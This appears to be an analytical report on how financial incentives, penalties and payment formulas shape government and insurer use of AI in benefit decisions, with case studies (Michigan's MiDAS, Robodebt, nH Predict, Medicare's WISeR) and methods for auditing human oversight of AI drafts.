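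The first of them started three months before the 2025 law took effect, so the law can't have prompted it. Georgia also had little immediate financial reason to buy the rest, because its error rate is high enough to exempt it from cost sharing until at least fiscal 2029. But the state legislature had ordered a plan to lower the error rate to 6 percent, and the state estimates that it would otherwise owe up to $540 million a year. Like the AFDC agencies, Georgia seems to be reacting more to how much it might owe than to when it would have to pay. The technology had also improved since 2020, so penalties don't fully explain the shift from robots to error-finding tools.

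Neither state's tool is much help to someone the state has wrongly refused. But Code for America's SNAP Policy Navigator, which uses Claude to answer caseworkers' questions, could help prevent wrongful refusals as well as overpayments and underpayments, whatever the state's reason for buying it. A correct answer about a medical deduction, for example, could prevent any of these errors. The tool gives a plain-language answer with sources and suggested next steps and leaves the decision to the caseworker, according to GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026).

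### A simulation of AI-assisted review

States that want fewer payment errors can choose between two kinds of software. A risk score flags cases likely to contain an error, but the reviewer still has to find it. A language model that reads the file can identify a specific problem, such as a wage figure that doesn't match the pay stub. Chohlas-Wood simulated both in November 2026, using federal quality control records from 48 states and the District of Columbia.

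He trained the risk score on records from fiscal 2022 and 2023 and applied it to those from 2024. The language model was imaginary. He took the errors that federal reviewers had recorded and assumed that AI could detect those that leave a trace in the file, such as a typing mistake or a misapplied rule, but not income that the household never reported. He then made these assumptions:

| | Ordinary check | Check of an AI flag |
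|---|---|---|
| What a reviewer examines | A whole category, such as earned income | One possible discrepancy |
| Time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting a real error | 50 percent | 80 percent |
| How well the AI performs | Not applicable | It flags 80 percent of detectable errors, and 80 percent of its flags are real |

Twenty-seven jurisdictions started with error rates of 6 percent or more. Reviewing cases by risk score brought 25 of them below 6 percent, and using AI flags alone brought 19 below it. When reviewers checked flagged cases first and then searched unflagged cases in order of risk, every jurisdiction except the District of Columbia fell below 6 percent. In the median jurisdiction where both methods worked, using the risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining it with AI flags.

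Much of this advantage follows from the assumptions. At Chohlas-Wood's labor cost of $40 an hour, checking a flag costs $3.33. The check corrects an error 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so each correction costs about $5.20. An ordinary check costs $6.67. Even if every category reviewers opened contained an error, they would correct only half of the errors, at $13.33 each. If only one category in five did, each correction would cost $67.

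Chohlas-Wood changed his assumptions one at a time, and combined review remained cheaper in most jurisdictions, though the savings varied a lot.

| Assumption | Cost of risk-only review relative to combined review |
|---|---|
| Main assumptions | About 7 times |
| Checking a flag takes 10 minutes | 4.2 times |
| An ordinary check takes 5 minutes | 3.5 times |
| The risk score knows exactly which cases contain errors | 3.0 times |
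| Ordinary checks correct 80 percent of errors | 2.8 times |

He did not separately vary the share of flags that identify real errors, though an earlier tool in Rhode Island flagged cases that had none. If only 20 percent of flags were real, each correction would cost about $21 by the same arithmetic. His costs also leave out building the software and connecting it to a state's systems. The public records exclude ineligible households, so most states start his analysis with error rates below their official ones, which makes 6 percent easier to reach.

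The simulation can still help a state decide what to test. The review costs were generally far below even the smallest cost-sharing bill, so a state near a threshold could afford a tool much less effective than Chohlas-Wood assumed. The state may also be able to start without AI. Chohlas-Wood describes a state that projected a 25 percent cut in its error rate from reviewing cases chosen by three simple rules. Experienced staff there could check a case's income in under five minutes.

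The simulation can't show whether AI would delay decisions or refuse more eligible people. Chohlas-Wood warns that reviews before payment could slow approvals and lead to more requests for documents, especially when a flag is wrong, but he did not measure either effect. The records contain only households that were receiving SNAP, so his results could not include wrongly refused families.

### How federal agencies justify AI

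Knowing what agencies normally say when they buy AI makes it easier to tell whether a penalty influenced a purchase. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) studied the public lists in which federal agencies describe their AI systems. They searched 2,821 answers about expected benefits in the 2025 list for words associated with different goals.

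| Goal | Share of answers that mention it |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 44.7 percent |
| Accuracy or consistency | 15.0 percent |
| Safety or security | 6.1 percent |
| Access to services | 5.7 percent |
| Equity or fairness | 0.5 percent |

Efficiency came up three times as often as accuracy, partly because the researchers searched for many more words and phrases about efficiency. The list also covers every kind of federal AI, from medical imaging to cybersecurity, most of which has nothing to do with benefit deadlines. Saving time therefore seems to be the usual reason for buying AI, with or without a penalty for delay. If an agency under a deadline buys a tool for speed, that alone is weak evidence that the deadline was the cause. Michigan's case is more informative, because the state justified its tool by accuracy even though it had so many late applications.

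The lists also show that an agency can use AI to review its refusals. The Social Security Administration has a model that finds disability claims it can probably approve quickly, and others, including one called Targeted Denial Review, that flag decisions with a high likelihood of error. SNAP agencies could build something similar, but reducing wrongful refusals would not save them enough money to pay for it.

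Agencies reported less about preparing staff. Only 18.1 percent of the high-impact systems in use, those that can significantly affect people's rights or safety, had established training for their operators. VA left the training question blank for all of its systems, although it later completed its risk-management answers for most of them.

### Reading a procurement

An agency's contract, budget request and any corrective action plan are good evidence of how it will use an AI tool, even before the tool is running. The first thing to look for is the number the agency has promised to change. In Georgia's 2026 plan, that number is the payment error rate, which the legislature wants at or below 6 percent. The plan has no target for deciding applications sooner, so if a second review would make a case late, managers have more reason to keep the review than to meet the deadline.

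The error rate could also improve without better work. Georgia has asked USDA to let it sample only cases that staff acted on in the review month, instead of all active cases. The state argues that this would show the effect of its improvements sooner. It would also leave out households whose circumstances have had several months to change, and their cases probably contain more errors.

An agency's choice of tool may also depend on whether the tool can lower the error rate in time to reduce the next penalty. Georgia expects ending its simpler renewal form to lower its error rate to between 11 and 12 percent, starting in fall 2026. The drop would mostly affect the rate for fiscal 2027, which under current law sets the state's bill for fiscal 2030. The rate would still be in the top band, so Georgia would need its AI tools to remove at least another point or two before it saved anything. Had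 the same improvement come a year earlier, Georgia would have lost its exemption and owed about $540 million for fiscal 2029. Managers who notice that a tool can't affect the next bill may put off using it or look for something quicker, such as renewing cases more often.

The final step is to list the ways the agency could fail an applicant and the figure that each failure would worsen. In Georgia's plan, an overpayment or underpayment would raise the error rate. A late approval, a wrongful denial or an eligible family giving up during renewal would not worsen any of the plan's measures for the tools, although USDA measures some of these failures separately.

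To fill those gaps, Lim asked the state how many cases it closed for procedural reasons, how many of those households came back within 30, 60 or 90 days, how long applications took and how many households completed their renewals. In September 2026, he wrote that he had not received these figures. They had become more important because the share of renewals for four-month periods had risen from 9.8 percent in March to 30.5 percent in June, and the state planned three-month periods for households that report no income.

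Lim wants the state to report how many cases the AI model flags, how many of those contain an error, and whether the corrections raise or lower benefits. A buyer could require the same figures in the contract. If nearly all the corrections lower benefits, the model may be missing underpayments, which made up about an eighth of Georgia's payment errors in fiscal 2024.

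## Organizations that gain money from refusals

When a SNAP agency wrongly refuses a household, it saves at most a share of the benefit. Other organizations can gain much more by refusing people. An unemployment agency may keep the fines it imposes for fraud, a government may count recovered benefits toward a budget target, and an insurer keeps the money it doesn't spend on care. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people who are disabled or at least 65, now pays technology companies a share of what it saves when they turn down a request.

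### Michigan's fraud fines

MiDAS, the system that accused about 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud, cost $47 million and ran for almost two years without active human oversight, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. People who later sued said it spread a worker's earnings evenly over each three-month quarter. A worker who earned $6,000 in six weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned about $460 in each of the 13 weeks, including those when she claimed benefits. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply within ten days as fraud. It also accused people based on incomplete information because of a fault in importing data.

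Claimants had to repay the benefits plus a fine of up to four times that amount. The fines went into the agency's contingent fund, which reportedly grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. That December, state lawmakers voted to use $10 million of it to balance the budget, the Guardian reported. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, called for a full audit of the fund, according to Michigan Public (2016).

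The well-known 93 percent error rate comes from an early review of cases that the computer had decided (Associated Press, 2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed all 62,784 fraud cases from the period that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The error rate was roughly half as high when staff were involved, but still too high to justify accusing people of fraud.

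The agency collected less from these accusations than the size of the fines suggests. It owed refunds in only 13 percent of the cases it had reversed by May 2017 and had paid back $722,093, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In many cases it had collected nothing toward the fine. A state spokesman said the agency had taken "significant steps" to reform.

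Better software would have prevented some false accusations, such as those caused by missing data. But fraud requires intent, which earnings records can't show. The agency's own appeal results were also a warning, because the fraud finding was upheld in only 8 percent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Many people could not appeal in time because the notices the agency sent in 2014 were so poor.

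FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the agency said in fall 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. In 2018, the agency opened 4,506 investigations into people who might have hidden pay or not really been unemployed, and imposed $36,756 in fraud penalties (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023). It could evidently run the program without fining people on the earlier scale.

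### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on similar arithmetic. From 2015 to 2019, the government divided people's yearly income in tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and demanded repayment if the result didn't match the income they had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and spent the other six on benefits would seem to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Staff had previously asked employers for the real figures. Under Robodebt, recipients had to provide them by finding payslips that were sometimes years old.

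The government expected the scheme and its later extensions to save about A$4.7 billion. In 2023, a Royal Commission called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income this way did not fit the law, but the cabinet approved the scheme without hearing this advice. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. He rejected the finding and said he had relied on his department's advice. Defenders pointed out that recipients had a chance to correct the figures.

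According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It later had to repay the money. The Royal Commission calculated that the scheme cost A$971 million and saved A$406 million.

The software did the division correctly, so a more accurate model would not have prevented this. The fault was in the rule, and officials had reasons to keep it, because checking with employers took staff time and the budget already included the savings. Members of the appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted each ruling for the person involved but did not appeal to a higher court, where a loss would have applied to everyone. It kept averaging until a test case forced it to concede in November 2019.

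### Insurers' algorithms

In Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, the government pays an insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer keeps what it doesn't spend. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get approval before treating a patient. Many insurers hire technology firms to decide whether to approve treatment, according to the USC Schaeffer Center.

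UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need nursing home care after leaving the hospital. In 2023, the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the prediction, and later within 1 percent, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. A Senate investigation found that the company refused 10.9 percent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022.

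Doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the investigative news organization ProPublica. Software had already picked out claims whose diagnosis didn't match the treatment, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. When Cigna considered adding one test to this system, it estimated in an internal document that 5 percent of patients would appeal.

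UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a guide for planning care and that doctors make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules. Cigna says its software is simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it reviews claims after treatment, so nobody goes without care. Patients whose claims are refused may still be billed for the treatment. Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, acknowledge that faster reviews could get patients treated sooner but describe worrying reports of inappropriate refusals.

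Patients have brought class actions against both companies. In 2025, federal judges dismissed parts of each case and let the rest go ahead. The surviving claims against UnitedHealth concern whether it broke a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. Neither ruling decided whether the insurers had wrongly refused care.

How often patients win appeals is a poor estimate of how often insurers wrongly refuse care, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth lawsuit use this measure to allege that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. Across all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of refused requests and fully or partly won 81.7 percent of those appeals, according to the health research group KFF. But when federal inspectors examined a sample of requests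 refused in 2019, including those nobody had appealed, they found that 13 percent of them met Medicare's rules.

The accuracy of nH Predict therefore remains unclear. If it is inaccurate, a better version would help, but a 1 percent target would still pressure staff to follow it when it was wrong about a particular patient. At Cigna, more accurate software would have flagged fewer valid claims for refusal. The doctors' review could hardly have caught the software's mistakes, because 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file.

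Deadlines add to the pressure. Most public-sector health plans have had to meet new time limits for prior authorization since January 2026, Undark (2026) reports. Insurers have also promised to require prior authorization for fewer services, which would speed up care without faster reviews.

### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization until January 2026, when it began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Doctors in six states must now request approval in advance for certain services, such as steroid injections for back pain, or have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays. A private company reviews the requests in each state, usually with the help of AI.

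The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, pays the companies for refusals. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a company earns the following for each refusal of a prior authorization request that stands:

payment = 0.25 × B × (1 − D) × Q

B is what Medicare has typically spent on the service in that area, including related charges on the same day. D is the share of claims for the service that Medicare was already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025. Including D keeps companies from getting credit for savings that predate them. Q is a quality multiplier based partly on accuracy and speed.

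| Quality score | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 85 to 100 | 100 percent |
| 60 to 84 | 95 percent |
| Below 60 | 90 percent |

Suppose a procedure costs Medicare $1,000 and D is 10 percent. The company earns $225 for refusing it, or $202.50 with the worst quality score. It earns nothing for an approval but pays for the review either way. A company that fell from the top quality band to the bottom could make up the loss by issuing about 11 percent more refusals that stand.

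CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes other safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The company loses its payment if a resubmission succeeds within 120 days or the patient wins an appeal. It can earn only one payment per patient for a given service. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payments or remove a company from the program. Doctors who make at least ten requests and have at least 90 percent approved can become exempt from review.

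The first months went badly. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle rancher, went for one of his regular back injections and learned that he now needed approval. He had to return for the injection, and spent 10 hours on the road in total (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). Companies were supposed to decide requests within three days, but one took 83, according to records that the digital rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

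CMS warned four of the six companies within three months. It told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, and questioned Virtix's pattern of refusals, according to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, in Arizona, blamed a rushed start and said its problems had not affected clinical reviews.

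The payment formula doesn't explain these delays well, because a company earns nothing from a request it hasn't decided. One company, Innovaccer, even told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was. That may have been the only practical option, but it would have earned the company nothing.

The formula gives companies a clearer reason to refuse too often. In Texas, they initially approved 62 percent of requests, and 84 percent after human review, compared with 92 percent in Medicare Advantage nationally, according to a Washington Post analysis cited by AASM, a sleep medicine association. The companies thus later approved more than half of the requests they had first refused, and a more accurate first review could have spared those patients a wait. But the comparison with Medicare Advantage isn't quite fair, because CMS chose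 services for WISeR that it considered prone to waste.

CMS has some grounds for that suspicion. Medicare spending per person on skin substitutes, a wound treatment, ranged from $143 in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. Differences in the severity of patients' wounds are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The best early evidence comes from a study in the medical journal JAMA that compared the six states with the rest of the country. Back injections fell by 15 percent and other targeted services by about 20 percent, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, which suggests WISeR caused the drop. The drop in injections shrank from 21 percent in the first quarter to 9 percent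 in the second, perhaps because doctors learned what the reviewers wanted. The study can't show how much of the lost care was needed.

To answer that, CMS could have independent doctors review a random sample of refusals, including those nobody challenged. It could also compare the companies with Medicare's regular contractors, which it pays for the cost of their reviews rather than for refusals. In June 2026, Democratic lawmakers asked for more data, including how many refusals the companies reversed after a discussion with the patient's doctor (Olsen (2026), in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

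WISeR may not last long enough for a full answer. GAO ruled in May that CMS should have sent Congress the notice that created the program (GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026)). The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal, but a House committee had already approved a bill that would bar federal money for the program. The stopgap spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on December 11, 2026.

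### What a wrongful refusal is worth

To judge whether an organization has a financial reason to ignore its wrongful refusals, compare what it gains from one with what it expects to lose. It comes out ahead if

G > p × L

G is the organization's gain from a wrongful refusal, p is the chance that the person appeals, and L is the organization's cost of losing the appeal, including any money it must give back. This assumes that wrongly refused people who appeal always win. If they sometimes lose, p should be the chance that they appeal and win.

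Michigan's figures allow an estimate of p. People appealed 4,955 fraud findings, and if 92 percent of those appeals succeeded, they overturned about 4,560 wrong findings. Among the cases nobody appealed, the agency later reversed about 34,170 findings made by the computer alone and 9,940 that had involved staff. That makes about 48,670 wrong findings, of which about 9 percent were overturned on appeal.

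If the agency only had to return the money when it lost an appeal, it could expect to lose about 9 cents for each dollar it gained from a false accusation. For appeals alone to make false accusations unprofitable, each loss would have had to cost the agency about 11 times what it gained. The estimate is rough because the 92 percent may not apply to exactly the same appeals, but false accusations would have stayed profitable even if twice as many appeals had succeeded.

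Lawsuits add to the expected loss. Michigan's $20 million settlement comes to about $410 per wrong finding, less than the fine on many claims. Australia's test case cost the government far more than any single appeal because it undermined the whole scheme.

For WISeR, the main risk to the company is that the doctor resubmits the request. Suppose a second review costs the company $100. In the earlier example, the company then gains $225 from a wrongful refusal if the doctor gives up and loses $100 if the doctor resubmits and succeeds. It makes money on average unless at least 69 percent of doctors do so. CMS is right that free resubmissions encourage accurate first decisions, but they may not be enough when a busy clinic can offer the patient something else.

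A more accurate model does not change this calculation. If G is greater than p × L, an organization that cared only about money would refuse even a person whom a perfect model had identified as eligible. Real organizations also have to consider the law, their reputation and the consciences of their staff, and Innovaccer's decision to approve every request shows that they don't always take the profitable option. But when refusing is this profitable, a better model will prevent wrongful refusals only if the organization is willing to give up the money.

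## Auditing how an office really uses its AI

Michigan's SNAP agency and UnitedHealth both say that people, not software, make the final decisions. An inspector, such as a state auditor, needs better evidence than their word. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), cites evidence that organizations do not consistently give people a meaningful role in automated decisions. The EDPS, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person to the process does not by itself prevent wrong decisions.

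The inspector should start with what managers demand of staff, then look at what staff do with the AI's output, and finally measure how many decisions are wrong.

### Targets and minutes

The inspector should first collect every target that staff work to, including daily quotas, deadlines, rankings and the penalties in contractors' contracts. Some targets are unwritten, so the inspector should also ask caseworkers what gets them into trouble. These conversations can turn up other problems. Ho and colleagues describe a state where some workers didn't know they were working with a software robot and thought its requests for individual review came from a colleague who was shirking.

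The auditor next works out how many minutes staff have for each case. Suppose a team has 3,600 minutes a day for casework and a daily quota of 180 cases, which leaves 20 minutes per case. If an interview takes 15 minutes and checking the AI's draft against the file takes 10, staff can't do both for every case, however well the agency has trained them.

Staff also need the authority to disagree with the AI. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on human oversight of AI in public benefits, recommends that agencies write down whether staff can overrule the AI completely or only adjust its answer within a margin. It also recommends giving staff more time as caseloads grow and not rewarding speed. The report, published by two advocacy organizations, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, acknowledges that there is little research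 on what good oversight looks like in practice, so its recommendations are mostly informed judgment.

An inspector can check some of this by using the software. If accepting a draft takes one click but changing it takes a written explanation and a supervisor's approval, busy staff have a reason to accept it.

### What staff do with the drafts

To study how an office uses its AI, the inspector needs the AI's original draft, the final decision, and a record of how long the caseworker had the case open. Some software may overwrite the draft when a caseworker edits it, so an agency should require the vendor to keep both versions.

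ICO's *Human review* recommends logging each time a person overrides the AI, with the reason. But if staff have to explain only their changes, the log discourages them from making any. An office could avoid this by also asking staff why they accepted a few randomly chosen drafts.

The records should show whether staff use the tool at all. In 1989, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tested software that told its telephone staff what to ask taxpayers. Early results suggested a 21 percent improvement in accuracy, but GAO pointed out that the IRS hadn't considered whether staff had used the software properly, or at all. Ho and colleagues report that the White House budget office refused to keep funding the experiment without more testing.

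Time per case is informative mainly when the inspector compares easy cases with hard ones. A caseworker may need only a minute to check a renewal for a retiree whose income hasn't changed. A caseworker who also spends a minute on a household with three jobs and five pay stubs is probably not reading the pay stubs. Long times are harder to interpret, because someone may have left the file open over lunch.

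The share of drafts that staff change proves little about how an office uses its AI, though it is the most tempting number to rely on. The table illustrates this with four invented offices that each handle 1,000 drafts.

| Office | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts corrected | Correct drafts made wrong | Share of drafts changed | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI, careful staff | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 percent | 1 |
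| Weaker AI, careless staff | 50 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 percent | 46 |
| Weaker AI, careful staff | 50 | 40 | 10 | 5 percent | 20 |
| Weaker AI, staff change drafts at random | 50 | 3 | 47 | 5 percent | 94 |

The first two offices change the same small number of drafts, but one makes 46 times as many wrong decisions as the other. The last two also change the same number as each other, but one of them would do better if it accepted every draft.

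The inspector needs to know whether staff change wrong drafts more often than correct ones. In the third office, staff change 80 percent of the wrong drafts and about 1 percent of the correct ones, while in the fourth they change about 5 percent of each. To calculate these shares, the inspector has to know which drafts were wrong, so reviewers must work out the right answer for a random sample of both changed and unchanged drafts.

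A low rate of changes is still a reason to look further. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the UK regulator's view that organizations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Their decisions may legally count as fully automated. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban add that senior staff should investigate if the rate suddenly drops. Either a better model or a higher quota could cause such a drop.

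### Deciding cases again

To measure outcomes, experienced reviewers should decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the AI's draft or the original decision. The sample should include approvals, denials, closed cases and withdrawn applications. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also recommends sampling positive and negative outcomes.

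Denials need particular attention because staff may check them less. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who carefully weighs the successful candidate's answers but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. An inspector who sampled only the people hired would miss the careless rejection.

The history of AFDC showed that reading the file is not enough to find wrongful denials. Reviewers should contact the applicant and look for the missing document themselves. They should record wrong decisions separately from faulty letters, although SNAP's official rate combines the two. When an applicant has withdrawn, they should ask why. Some people will have found work, but a caseworker may have told others they had no chance.

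For each wrong decision, reviewers should also record where the mistake began. *A State of Improper Denial* (2025), a National Employment Law Project brief on federal unemployment data, notes that some improper denials happen because workers misunderstand a question on a form. In such cases, rewriting the question might help more than replacing the AI.

The inspector should compare busy weeks with quiet ones, since staff are most likely to skip checks when the queue is full. Error rates can vary a lot from week to week. State auditors found that an AI tool Wisconsin's unemployment agency used to clear claims had a projected weekly error rate ranging from 5.5 to 26.8 percent over six months, although an official said it had made "no mistakes." Ho and colleagues caution that it is unclear how this compares with the official measure of staff decisions. The agency had tested the tool only before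 using it, and rejected the auditors' call for ongoing tests.

Busy weeks may also bring harder cases. If a factory closes, for instance, an unemployment office will receive many disputed claims at once. The inspector should therefore compare cases of the same type.

### How many denials to check

Suppose reviewers decide 400 randomly chosen denials again and find that 40, or 10 percent, were wrong. The usual 95 percent interval is

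p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share found wrong and n is the number of cases. With p = 0.10 and n = 400, the square root is 0.015, so the margin is about 3 percentage points and the interval runs from about 7 to 13 percent. If the office issued 20,000 denials that year, it wrongly refused roughly 1,400 to 2,600 people.

That is precise enough to show that an office has a serious problem, but not to show a modest improvement. If reviewers checked another 400 denials a year later and found 13 percent wrong, the increase could easily be chance. The inspector would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real change only if the error rate rose to about 17 percent or fell to about 5 percent. To detect a fall from 10 to 8 percent with the same reliability, reviewers would need about 3,200 denials from each year.

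Splitting the sample makes each estimate less precise. With 200 denials from busy weeks and 200 from quiet ones, the inspector could reliably detect a rise in the error rate from 10 to 20 percent, but would probably miss a rise to 13 percent.

The precision of an audit depends much more on the number of cases sampled than on their share of the total. The EDPS checklist gives 10 percent as an example of how much of a decision log to sample. In an office with 500 denials, that would be 50 cases, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. In an office with 50,000 denials, it would be 5,000 cases, with a margin of less than 1 point.

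TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes, shows how imprecise a sample can be. The auditors planned for an error rate of 10 percent and a margin of error of 6 points. They listened to 200 recorded calls to the IRS and found poor service in 26 percent. For one group of phone lines, they estimated 34 percent, with an interval from about 21 to 48 percent. An inspector who plans for a low error rate and finds a high one should expect a wider margin and may need a second sample.

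### Test cases with known errors

An inspector can also give staff cases in which the AI's draft contains a deliberate mistake, then count how many of the mistakes they catch. The EDPS checklist recommends this when it won't harm anyone or make staff perform worse. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping," in which testers supply misleading information to see whether reviewers' input is meaningful.

The IRS has used a version of this method for decades. In 1988, GAO anonymously called the agency's help line 1,908 times and got wrong answers to 36 percent of its test questions, according to GAO's *Tax Administration*. Most errors occurred when staff didn't ask for enough information or the law had recently changed. The IRS then created its own test, which GAO describes as a set of 62 questions that callers put to staff anonymously.

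The two agencies soon disagreed about what counted as a correct answer. GAO's *IRS' Telephone Assistance Program* (1989) criticized the IRS for reporting an error rate based on only 29 of the 62 questions, and for wanting to accept incomplete and potentially misleading answers. GAO later scored 577 of the calls and found 67.2 percent correct, according to its *Tax Administration* (1990). The IRS found 62.8 percent correct across all 14,876 calls, so its scoring was not obviously generous overall. GAO still rejected a change to the criteria that had raised the IRS's results. An inspector can avoid such disputes by getting everyone to agree on the correct answers before the test.

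In a benefits office, the mistakes should resemble ones the AI makes. A draft might leave out a rent payment, count one pay stub twice or refuse someone for lacking a document that is already in the file. Some mistakes should raise the benefit and others should lower or deny it. If SNAP staff catch most of the overpayments but few of the wrongful denials, they are focusing on the errors that cost the state most.

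The test cases should use fictional applicants, and the software must stop any payment or letter from going out. Renewals that don't need an interview are the easiest to fake. The errors should be rare enough not to make staff unusually alert. Managers should tell staff that test cases exist, but not which ones they are. Knowing about the tests may also make staff more careful, so a single round could make the office look better than it normally is. Regular testing would give more realistic results.

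If staff catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the 95 percent interval for their catch rate is about 69 to 91 percent. Planted errors are also useful for comparing busy and quiet weeks, because the inspector can make them equally difficult. With 100 planted errors in each kind of week, a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 60 percent would be easy to detect.

Experience may not protect staff from such errors. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both experienced and inexperienced radiologists.

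### Appeals, satisfied users and past work

A low number of successful appeals is weak evidence that an office rarely refuses people wrongly. In Michigan's fraud cases, appeals overturned only about 9 percent of the wrong findings. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban explain that people who want to appeal often have no lawyer, can't understand how the system reached its decision and struggle with the formal procedure. Hearing officers may also defer to the algorithm.

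Successful appeals can rise even when decisions improve. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 100 people one year, and 10 of them appeal and win. The next year it wrongly refuses 80, but 16 of them appeal and win because the refusal letters are clearer. Successful appeals have risen by 60 percent, although wrongful refusals have fallen by 20 percent.

User satisfaction is not good evidence of accuracy either. In the Colorado trial, all eight adjudicators called the AI tool useful, although it made almost no difference to their work. Applicants may also judge an office by things other than accuracy. In TIGTA's sample, IRS staff were courteous in more than 96 percent of calls, including many in which they dropped the call, left the taxpayer on hold too long or gave a wrong answer. Ho and colleagues still recommend surveys, because people deserve clear and respectful treatment as well as the right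 decision.

Comparing an AI tool's results with past work can make the tool look better than it is, as the Colorado trial showed. The timing of a launch can have the same effect. Some states reported fewer calls after introducing chatbots, but many had launched them at the height of the pandemic, and calls were bound to fall afterward. The share of unemployment decisions that passed the federal quality review also fell during the pandemic, from over 80 percent to below 60, so almost any tool introduced at the low point would have seemed to help.

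A better comparison is with current work done without AI. An office could randomly choose some cases for staff to decide without it, which would also show whether staff can still do this work themselves.

### Evaluation as due process

Ho and colleagues argue that agencies have a legal duty to do this kind of testing. The US Constitution requires due process, meaning fair procedures, before the government takes away someone's benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that deciding which procedures are fair means weighing three things: what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interests, including cost. An agency that has never measured its errors can't weigh the second, so they conclude that evaluation is part of due process.

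They also doubt that individual hearings and lawsuits do enough to make a whole system accurate. In the federal case over Michigan's fraud system, much of the argument was about the wording of notices, not how the agency had designed and supervised the software. A judge in Missouri took a different approach with the state's SNAP agency, which had too few staff to interview everyone and then denied people benefits for missing interviews. The judge ordered the agency to report its average call waiting times and the share of denials due to missed interviews, both of which an inspector could check.

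Their reading of what due process requires is persuasive, but they acknowledge that no existing law explicitly imposes such a broad duty. Courts are also usually reluctant to tell agencies how to run their studies.

Another difficulty is that agencies often don't measure the accuracy of the people whom AI would help or replace. If AI had to pass a test but staff did not, an agency might keep a slow, inaccurate manual process to avoid testing. Ho and colleagues respond that testing should depend on the risk, and that an agency with no accuracy figures for its staff should be able to collect them while it tries out the AI. Simple software that digitizes forms may need only spot checks, while a system that decides claims alone needs much more testing.

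### Cost, privacy and surveillance

Audits take skilled staff away from casework, and a small agency may not have anyone to spare. If a thorough review takes four hours at $40 an hour, checking 400 denials costs $64,000. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that the cost of oversight will probably offset some of the savings agencies hope to get from AI. They think agencies should count this cost before buying, and should be very cautious about AI they can't afford to oversee.

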